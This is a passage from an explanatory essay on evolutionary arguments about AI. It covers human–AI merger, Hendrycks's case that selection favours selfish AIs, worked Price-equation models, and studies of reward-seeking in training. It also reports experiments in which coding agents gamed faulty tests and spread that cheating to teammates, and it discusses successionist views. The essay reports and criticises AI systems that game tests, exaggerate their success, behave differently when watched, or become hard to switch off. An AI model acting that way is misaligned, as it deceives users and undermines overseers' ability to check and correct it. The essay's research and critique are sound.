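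Even with inheritance, the transition would be incomplete if people could still reproduce without AI. Families have handed farms down for generations, and a good farm could help a family raise more children. Nobody considers a family and its farm a single organism, because the children can move to the city and start families there. Rainey accepts that people do not at first need their devices to reproduce, but expects selection to create that dependence later. He thinks this is more likely with AI than with a hammer because AI learns and responds to its user.

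In his 2026 paper, Rainey says an AI like the one he and Hochberg described would remain "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality" as long as the human–AI pair did not reproduce. It could act only as a scaffold, changing which people do well. He thinks the clearest candidate for a new individual is an AI that children reliably inherit from their parents. AIs could also reproduce independently and then form partnerships with people, much as the ancestor of mitochondria did with its host.

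Inheritance from parent to child would also be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took ten weeks, but 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. Strong selection might require fewer generations, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, less than one generation from now. If his forecast is even roughly right, this kind of merger will come much too late to affect who controls AI.

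Companies might merge people and AI into one evolving unit sooner. Rainey suggests that a firm could store its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble the old one, and the market would favour firms that made such copies reliably. These firms would probably choose and keep workers who complied with the AI's decisions. Copying a firm requires no human births, so this could happen within years. It would not be a full merger, because employees would still have children outside the firm and could resign. But firms could evolve while the people in them had less and less influence over their work.

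Becoming one evolving unit is also different from coming to share one mind, as McLuhan hoped the human family might. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to be a cognitive individual. A honeybee colony reproduces as a unit, but that alone does not show that it thinks as one.

### Wright's evolutionary destination

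Rainey treats merger as possible under certain conditions, not as the direction of evolution. The American journalist Robert Wright comes closer to seeing it as evolution's direction in *The God Test* (2026). According to The New Republic's review, *Adopt AI or Die?*, Wright presents advanced AI as a great mind that supersedes ours and as an outcome of evolution, possibly its last. The reviewer calls him a great fan of Teilhard.

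On this account, the book continues the tradition of directed evolution. But Wright also describes an epochal threat, and humanity could apparently fail the test, so the direction is less reassuring than Teilhard's Omega. The theory of major transitions gives little support to the idea of a destination. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith proposed the theory to explain how some lineages became complex, although there is no general reason to expect lineages to do so.

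### Merging on purpose

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed merging with machines as a deliberate strategy in a 2017 essay, which the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026). Altman wrote that we will be the first species "to design our own descendants". He wrote that we could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one.

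Altman has used "merge" to mean very different things. He suggested that a merger might begin with someone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. The friendship would be a merger only in a loose sense, and the uploaded brain would be a copy of a person that needed no body. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, which is closer to extension than to merger. Altman may have changed his mind, but Torres thinks he was trying to calm people who feared for their jobs.

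The choice Altman offered in 2017 also leaves out other possibilities. People could decide not to build a superintelligence, or they could build one that stays under their control. Merging is necessary to avoid being left behind only if neither happens.

Elon Musk has given a similar reason for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. He hopes a faster connection between brains and computers will help people keep up with AI. Neuralink's first patients had paralysis and used the implant to control a computer. This is extension in the ordinary sense, since the implant restores an ability they lost to injury or illness, and they do not pass it on to their children.

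A faster connection might also do less for a healthy person than Musk hopes. Minsky cited an estimate that people remember only a tiny part of what they see and hear. If memory is the limit, sending information into the brain faster would not make people learn faster. Faster signals out of the brain could still help people give instructions, if they could decide what they wanted as quickly.

Torres mainly criticizes uploading. Torres asks who would own the computers running uploaded minds, and predicts that technology billionaires would keep everyone else out. Like Moravec, Torres expects uploaded minds to share memories until they are hardly separate, and argues that they would be a new species of "digital posthumans". On this view, the merger Altman described as a way for humanity to survive would replace humanity.

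The prediction about billionaires is a guess about their motives, and companies often make more money by selling a technology widely. But selling it widely would not remove the problem of ownership, because anyone whose mind ran on a company's computers, rich or poor, would depend on that company to exist. The objection about a new species does not apply to someone with a small implant, who would still have a human body and could have human children.

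Defenders of merging can reply that adults should be free to enhance themselves, and that anyone who prefers an ordinary human life can keep it. That is a good answer to someone who merely dislikes what others do with their own bodies, but a weaker one when the reason for merging is that people who refuse will fall behind. Waring and Wood note that early farming made people less healthy and less well fed, yet farming states spread over most of the world because they were better organised and better armed than their neighbours. If employers come to prefer workers with brain implants, people could feel pressure to get them even if nobody forces them to.

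### A say over a faster partner

Suppose a woman merges with an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as she does. In one second, it can do what would take her nearly 17 minutes. She could still control it by setting its goals, reviewing what it had done and stopping it if she disapproved. Similarly, shareholders who meet once a year can dismiss managers who work every day, because the law enforces their vote and they can compare the results with what they wanted.

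An implant could make that review less reliable. If it could affect her moods or suggest thoughts, she might feel a wish to approve a plan and not know whether the wish was hers. She could judge this better if she were able to switch the AI off for a week and think again, but that safeguard would weaken as she came to depend on the AI for her memory or her job.

Competition could weaken her position further. Every decision that waits for her approval takes longer, so a rival who lets the AI act alone will get more done. She can insist on approving each decision and still keep up only if her judgment adds more than the delay takes away, or if everyone has to follow the same rule.

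Being indispensable to AI would not give people a say. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role", even though humans invented AI. In his account, control goes to whichever part of the merged unit is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. People would control reproduction at first, but AI, being much faster, would have the advantage in handling information.

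Hochberg is less worried. In the institute's 2025 announcement, he says the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many major transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still produced more complex and stable forms of life. But stability benefits the whole, and people, unlike mitochondria as far as anyone knows, care about what happens to the parts. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says that he and Rainey want people to steer the process so that humans cooperate with AI and keep their agency.

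They would have the best chance of doing so early on. If a law made children inherit their parents' AI, a legislature could repeal it, and people could still have children without the devices. But if humans and AIs came to depend on each other as the bacteria do in Rainey's models, the partnership would continue even after the law was repealed.

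## The argument that selection favours machines, 2000 to 2026

A merger would at least keep people part of what was evolving. Supporters of a more pessimistic view argue that competition will favour machines that do not need people, even if nobody sets out to build them. Since 2000 they have become more specific about which traits would win and why those traits would be bad for us.

### Joy and the southern marsupials

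In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had regarded intelligent robots as science fiction until the autumn of 1998, when he talked to Ray Kurzweil after they had both spoken at a conference. He came to think that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules, could make humans an endangered species. Unlike nuclear weapons, the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so one robot could become a million.

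Joy borrowed his picture of competition between humans and robots from Moravec, who had compared robots to the mammals of North America. When the Isthmus of Panama joined that continent to South America, northern species with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems moved south and, in Moravec's account, wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He reasoned that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of the land and energy that both need.

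Moravec's argument adds the competition for resources missing from George Eliot's 1879 version. But the exchange of mammals between North and South America was less one-sided than he suggested, since armadillos and opossums moved north and still live there. He also did not expect a completely free market, since he thought voters would tax the robot industries.

Joy had less faith in such arrangements and recommended relinquishment, which meant giving up the pursuit of the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Robots are a harder case because they make money. The competition that makes them dangerous also discourages companies from giving them up, since a company that did so would leave the market to its rivals.

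### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) asked in *The future of human evolution* what would happen if that competition continued. He rejected the belief that evolution leads to ever more worthwhile forms of life, and described two ways it could keep producing complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything that people care about.

In the first scenario, people can run their minds on computers and rent standard programs for particular mental tasks. They can rent a program to do arithmetic instead of learning it, and others to choose their words or manage their affairs. Those who hand over more of their thinking do better, so competition pushes people to replace more and more of their original minds. Eventually the economy may consist of programs exchanging signals, none of them conscious. Eliot's narrator had imagined much the same planet, but Bostrom explained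 how people might create it through choices that each made sense at the time.

In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggested that humour, music, dancing and play may have survived in humans partly because they once helped people show off their qualities to mates and allies. If minds found easier ways to prove their worth, those that still spent time on jokes would fall behind. The minds that leave the most copies might then be those that do endless, repetitive work.

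Both scenarios depend on unproven claims. The first assumes that the most productive designs would not be conscious, and the second that leisure does not make minds more productive. Bostrom offered them as possibilities, not forecasts. Still, they show that a population could become more capable every generation and end up containing nothing of value.

Bostrom argued that under certain conditions disaster could be prevented only by a globally coordinated policy of modifying the fitness function, the rule that links a being's traits to the number of copies it leaves. Such a policy might tax minds that had given up everything except work and subsidise those that still enjoyed themselves. It would have to be global because untaxed minds elsewhere would outgrow the taxed ones. It would also have to start while those who wanted it still had the power to enforce it. The policy carries a serious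 risk of its own, because an authority strong enough to enforce it could abuse its power or favour the wrong traits.

### Hendrycks's three premises

Bostrom was writing about the distant descendants of humans. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied similar reasoning to the AI that companies were already building. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued from three premises that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

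Hendrycks's first claim is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary, he argues, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Later systems will resemble earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, since developers reuse the designs and data that worked. Some systems will also spread more than others, which he compares to what happened with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same foundation as Google's Chrome.

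This premise is the easiest to accept, at least for a market with many competing systems. But the browser example fits poorly with the rest of Hendrycks's argument, because selection by users gave people faster and safer software. He answers that ideas can also spread while harming the people who hold them. Nazism spread among millions of Germans and led many of them to their deaths.

The second premise is that competition will weaken human choice. Hendrycks imagines a company that lets an AI run its advertising. After a year without mistakes, the managers stop checking its work, because checking costs money. They replace their detailed instructions with a general order to find customers, then give the AI a bank account and the power to hire staff. Another firm tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, rather than telling it to obey the law. That AI has more options, so it will sometimes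 beat a law-abiding one, and the stricter firm will lose business.

Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that this has begun. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody could tell from its program why it chose its moves. Developers chose performance over transparency, and Hendrycks expects them to keep doing so. He concedes that safety brings some commercial reward but thinks the demand for performance outweighs it. The comparison supports his point about transparency but is weaker evidence about human control, because AlphaZero still only played the games its developers gave it.

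The third premise is that selection favours selfish traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI's information spread at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends anything. He describes two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to survive. An AI may also gain users by flattering them or by seeming more useful than it is.

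The argument depends heavily on this broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also applies the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. The definition would also cover the mechanical loom. This breadth makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish machines, but readers who take "selfish" to mean lying and plotting will think the conclusion is stronger than it is. Showing that selection favours deception and the pursuit of power would require separate evidence.

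Evolution has also produced a good deal of kindness, and Hendrycks considers whether the causes of kindness in nature would protect us. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but he thinks very capable AIs would have as little to gain from trading favours with us as we have from trading them with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. Under the rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours an act of help when

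r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the one who receives help, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely related they are. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion does not depend on it.) Two copies of one AI are like clones, with an r of 1, while between an AI and a human r is roughly zero. Kin selection would therefore make AIs help one another, not us. Groups whose members cooperate may beat groups whose members do not, but he expects groups made up entirely of AIs to beat mixed ones.

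He also does not assume that intelligent AIs will be moral. For that to follow, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise pleasure might decide to replace humans with something that feels more of it.

This list omits sheepdogs. They help people because people bred from the helpful ones for many generations, even though the dogs are not our close relatives and do not reason about ethics. Whether AI will be like them depends on who does the selecting, which the mathematics of selection does not determine.

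### The Price equation

Hendrycks appeals to an equation that the American geneticist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of any trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, z̄ is the average across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. The number of copies an individual leaves is w, and w̄ is the average number. The covariance of copies with the trait, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated.

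The second term covers changes that happen during copying. Δz is the difference between an individual and its copies, and E takes the average across the population, giving more weight to individuals that leave more copies. This term is zero if copies are exact, but if copies do not resemble their parents at all, it can cancel the first term, so that selection does not change the population's average.

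As Hendrycks points out, nothing in the Price equation refers to genes. But the equation is true by definition of almost any population, including one that people breed carefully, so it cannot show that selfish AI will win. Someone would have to find out whether the covariance between selfishness and reproductive success is positive among AIs.

Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in a market exaggerate their own success, and that this makes customers copy them 5% more often than honest agents in each round. A round is one occasion on which customers decide which agents to keep and copy. If copies are exact and p is the share of agents that exaggerate, the Price equation becomes

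Δp = 0.05 × p × (1 − p) / (1 + 0.05p)

Exaggerators' share of the population rises by only about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first round, and after 47 rounds it is still about 9%. But growth is fastest when the two kinds are about equally common, and exaggerators reach half the population after about 94 rounds.

To find the whole journey from 1% to 99%, it is easier to follow the ratio of exaggerators to honest agents, which grows by 5% in every round. It starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 99 to 1, so it must grow 9,801-fold:

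ln(9,801) / ln(1.05) ≈ 188 rounds.

With an advantage of 20%, the same change takes about 50 rounds. At one round a year, 188 rounds would take nearly two centuries, but at one an hour they would take about eight days. This difference is why Hendrycks stresses that AIs might go through many generations in a few minutes.

Now suppose that customers dislike exaggeration and discard 10% of exaggerating agents each round. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 per round, so exaggerators decline even though they keep the same advantage. If they start at 99% of the population, they fall to 1% in about 162 rounds. Customers only have to discard more than about 4.8% of exaggerators per round to reverse the result.

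Customers would fail to stop exaggeration in two cases. If it brought a 20% advantage, discarding 10% of exaggerators in each round would not be enough, and the trait would take over in about 119 rounds. If customers could spot only a third of the exaggerators they would otherwise discard, they would remove about 3.3% in each round, and exaggeration would take over in about 617 rounds even with an advantage of 5%.

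Developers could also work on the second term by repairing agents instead of discarding them. If the original advantage is 5% and retraining makes 4% of the exaggerators' copies honest in each round, the trait settles at 16% of the population.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained in 2023 that people who predicted catastrophe from AI had not produced a formal model of how it would happen. He invited them to publish one so that others could examine its assumptions. He was criticising predictions of doom in general, but the criticism also applies to Hendrycks, whose main text names the Price equation without putting any numbers into it.

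Hendrycks could answer that useful predictions often come before detailed models. He notes that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and that the theory of evolution is much older than the discovery of what DNA does. But astronomers based their predictions on centuries of eclipse records, and there is no similar record of machines becoming more capable than people.

A better answer is to supply the model. Even the very simple calculation about exaggerating agents shows that people would need to measure how much an undesirable trait helps an AI to spread and how often users catch it. The calculation does not show that doom is likely, because its result depends on numbers that anyone could choose freely.

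The results of more elaborate models are just as conditional. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and serving another objective. In a sandbox (a closed test environment) where agents are copied only for completing the task, selection favours agents that always put the task first. This is true whatever objectives their designers gave them, because selection acts only on what agents do. The result supports Hendrycks if companies copy agents purely for their output, but it does not apply if people also copy agents for their restraint.

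### Boudry and the domestication of AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most Darwinian when variation is blind and nobody chooses the winners, and less so when intelligent agents plan the changes and select for what they want. They consider AI development a form of domestication, in which developers, like breeders, may select for docility and obedience. They argue that even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish machines, because customers have little reason to buy an assistant that works against them.

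Hendrycks could reply, much as Müller and colleagues did, that breeders can select only on what they observe. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learn to behave when others are watching. Similarly, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. An AI that recognised a test could also pass it and behave differently afterwards. In the example of the exaggerating agents, this corresponds to customers missing two exaggerators out of three.

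Breeders may also reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine. It kept rescuing children until people realised that it was pushing them in. The dog was domesticated and was doing what its reward encouraged. Boudry could answer that people who discover such a trick can stop rewarding it, which is true as long as they find out in time and still control the reward.

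The more difficult objection for Boudry is that domestication protects the breeder better than it protects the public. Some breeders produced fighting dogs because their customers wanted aggression. Similarly, a company may want an AI that obeys its managers and deceives everyone else, and an army may want one that kills. From their owners' point of view, such systems would be perfectly domesticated. For this reason, Hendrycks wants regulation as well as better training. He also suggests that cooperative AIs could work together to restrain selfish ones, though he admits that every safeguard he proposes has weaknesses.

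### Selection inside training

Developers breed AI most directly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The variants here are attempts by one model, not separate models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on 3 December, examines why some traits become more common during training. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, so that people can measure them instead of arguing about them in words. The researchers also checked it against real training runs with several methods and models. The framework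 is close to what Cowen asked for, although it models how traits spread during training, not how the world might end.

It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work on every kind of task. Suppose a model practises a hundred kinds of task equally often. A trick that suits one of them helps in only 1% of its practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards may help in all of it. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a toy model, similarly concludes that sufficiently varied training can make such reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

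Evidence from models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, each taught that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. This suggests that the effect is not universal, but it does not refute the first result, because the two models were trained differently.

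A model can also seek reward without misbehaving. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it, from reward hacking, in which it scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. Hendrycks describes a boat-racing program that went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. That program hacked its reward without reasoning about reward at all. A reward-seeking model might instead follow the rules because it expected the grader to catch violations, a reason that would no longer apply when nobody was checking.

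Hendrycks goes further and imagines fitness maximisers, AIs that deliberately put their own spread above everything else because those that value anything else lose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops a similar idea, with reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour. It calls the arrival of such AIs "far from certain", partly because developers have training techniques that can make well-behaved motives succeed nearly as well.

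Some traits may spread in training without being useful. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) applies an equation similar to one geneticists use to predict how selection on one trait changes others. In animals, for example, breeding for height also tends to increase weight. For a small language model working on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, the equation predicted that answers would become longer, even though longer answers to the same question tended to score worse. When the model had to answer directly in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), the equation predicted shorter answers, and their length fell from 28.8 to 8.0 tokens within five training steps.

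That is a problem for a simple version of Boudry's view, because breeders can get traits they did not select for. It is equally a problem for Hendrycks's third premise, because a trait that spreads as a side effect need not help the AI to spread. Long answers pose little threat to humanity, and van der Weij's framework does not show that dangerous traits will spread. It describes selection during training, which developers set up and can change, and the model still depends on them for every copy.

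### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can still change after training through contact with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the problem, while a cheat made its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

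Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

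In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat by a teammate cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejection gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the file marked it as accepted.

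To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat was planted to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

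A way of solving problems evolved here, not a population of AIs. No agent gained extra copies by cheating, and the models' internal settings never changed. If the population is the agents, the first term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and all the change comes from the second, because agents altered their behaviour after seeing what others did. If the population is the submitted work, accepted cheats did leave more imitations than rejected ones. This is cultural evolution of the kind violin makers practised, and it took a few rounds.

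But the cheating was only weakly inherited. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A trait that disappears when the task changes will not spread far over hundreds of rounds unless it enters a lasting shared memory or the data developers use to train the next model.

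The results also partly support Boudry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so working in a team does not make cheating inevitable. Differences in training may explain this, and customers who cared about cheating could choose accordingly. But Vaid notes that in another study, by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A customer might therefore pick a model that behaves well in one setting and badly in another.

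The most useful finding for Hendrycks is that an automatic check can spread the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but the system accepted it, and most agents cheated. Companies that save money by removing human checks could make the same mistake on a larger scale. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Real work may offer fewer or better chances to cheat.

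Neither Vaid's experiments nor van der Weij's framework tests whether AIs with bad traits win more customers, or whether people would be unable to get rid of them. A company that runs thousands of agents could begin to test this by recording how often each version cheated and how many copies of it the company made afterwards. If the versions that cheated more were also copied more, the covariance in the Price equation would be positive, and Hendrycks could replace the imaginary 5% advantage with a measured one.

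## The case for letting AI succeed us, 2013 to 2026

Joy and Hendrycks thought machines might outcompete humanity and wanted to prevent it. Successionists think AI ought to take humanity's place, even if no humans survive. Moravec and Minsky softened this idea by calling the machines our children. Since 2013 others have defended it more bluntly, and in October 2026 a remark by Elon Musk started an argument over whether he had joined them.

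### Page, Sutton and the "worthy successor"

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the best-known early example, although the story comes from Musk. At his birthday party in the Napa Valley, Musk told Page that people had to make sure the future still contained humans, and not only conscious machines. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone prejudiced in favour of their own species. Musk retold the story in December 2026 on a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translates into Chinese. He said he had asked Page which team he was on, and had then founded OpenAI to counterbalance Google. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the party to 2013, while Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) dates the accusation to 2015. Page may have meant something milder than Musk heard, such as that digital minds would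 matter too.

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that the machines might "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. In 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that urges people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Samuel reports that Verdon calls the movement a "meta-religion" and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

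In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. He told the audience they could forever tie their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that AI might carry it much further than humanity can. Samuel, who was there, talked afterwards to a biologist who wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if nobody did. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because AI had learned from human writing.

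It is hard to say how many people agree with them. Samuel writes that this is not a fringe view and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but attending does not mean agreeing. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, describes an essay by David Price in the *Wall Street Journal* about technologists he calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline goes further than the article, which says that some of them are "pretty okay" with humanity being replaced, not that they hope for it.

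At the other extreme, Torres (2026) claims in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want AI to take over. This is probably close to true of the general public, but neither Torres nor Samuel cites a survey.

### Musk's three remarks about a bootloader

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. Ginevra Davis gives some of the background in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026). In 2012 Musk had told Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there, and Musk had no answer.

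Musk repeated the metaphor in April 2025, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", this time without calling it unfortunate. Davis reads the post as showing that Musk had tried for a decade to reconcile superintelligence with a human future and had given up, though with some awe at what was coming. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that humans would probably no longer be in control in ten years.

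Musk made his third remark in a discussion about what to call AI. President Trump had ordered the American government to call it "Super Intelligence", and on 4 October 2026 Musk announced that he would do the same, according to *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026). Another user said Musk had been calling it that in 2014. Musk replied on 5 October that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

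Many readers, several of whom Torres quotes, took this as an endorsement of human replacement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines", and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people were building "a successor species". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* concludes from that interview that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as a restatement of his old warning and says he was still worried about safety.

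The post does not say that humans should disappear. A retiring teacher might call a brilliant pupil a great success without wanting to die when the pupil graduates. As Davis notes, a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader either, although the program has nothing left to do once the computer is running. But Musk's judgment had clearly changed since 2014, when he thought being a bootloader would be a misfortune. In 2026 he described a way to be a successful one.

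In a later interview, on 20 October, he told Isaacson that the risk to human existence remained and that it made no engineering sense to expect people to stay in control of something far more intelligent. In the interview, which 虎嗅网 also translated, he compared humans under superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people watch from a distance. He hoped that a curious AI would value human civilisation as interesting to study. Curiosity is a weak protection, though, since scientists are curious about mice and still harm them in experiments.

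In December the *Tablet* interviewer asked whether being a bootloader was a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence at least a millionfold, but he did not think humans should give way to it. His ideal was the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which friendly superintelligent AIs look after people. He also criticised "extinctionists" who think the Earth would be better off without humans, and said they should start with themselves.

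Musk's main reason for keeping humans was that nobody yet knows how reliable digital intelligence is, whereas people have shown that they can survive on Earth. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) describes this as an engineering argument, not a sentimental one. It makes humanity a backup system, and an engineer who trusts the new system eventually stops maintaining the backup. If machines ran without serious failures for a thousand years, this reason would be gone. Musk would then have to rely on his other reason, that he is on the human team, which Page called prejudice.

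### The argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton claims that succession is inevitable and so advises against resisting it. Davis supports the claim of inevitability by arguing that a superintelligence will act in ways that humans cannot conceive of, let alone counter in advance. Davis concludes that there is probably nothing anyone can do to make sure its creation goes well.

This is a serious but inconclusive reason to doubt that people could control a superintelligence. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will try to win and that it will do nothing outside the game. People might similarly foresee what goals a superintelligence would pursue without foreseeing how it would achieve them. But they would first have to give it the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

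Even if people could not control a superintelligence, they might decide not to build one. Competition between companies and countries makes that difficult but not impossible, and even Kokotajlo does not think the outcome is fixed.

Even if succession were certain to happen one day, it could still be bad. Everyone will die eventually, but doctors still treat patients. The timing of succession would also matter. If AI were going to end human life, a ten-year delay would give 8.3 billion people up to 83 billion more years of life in total, not counting anyone born in the meantime.

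Sutton's advice makes more sense if resistance would do harm without achieving anything. A government that knows it will lose a war may save lives by negotiating early, but it will get better terms while it can still fight. If succession by AI were inevitable, that would therefore be a reason to prepare and perhaps to bargain, but not to welcome it.

Davis offers the consolation that being a bootloader is not necessarily bad, since people often act as bootloaders for other people, as the immigrants who came through Ellis Island did. But the immigrants chose to go, many of them for children they loved and whose happiness they could understand, while most people have not chosen to make way for AI. Davis also concedes that humans living under AI would be right to feel marginalised, and that carbon-based life might become "a small footnote in the cosmic story".

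### Where evolution becomes a duty

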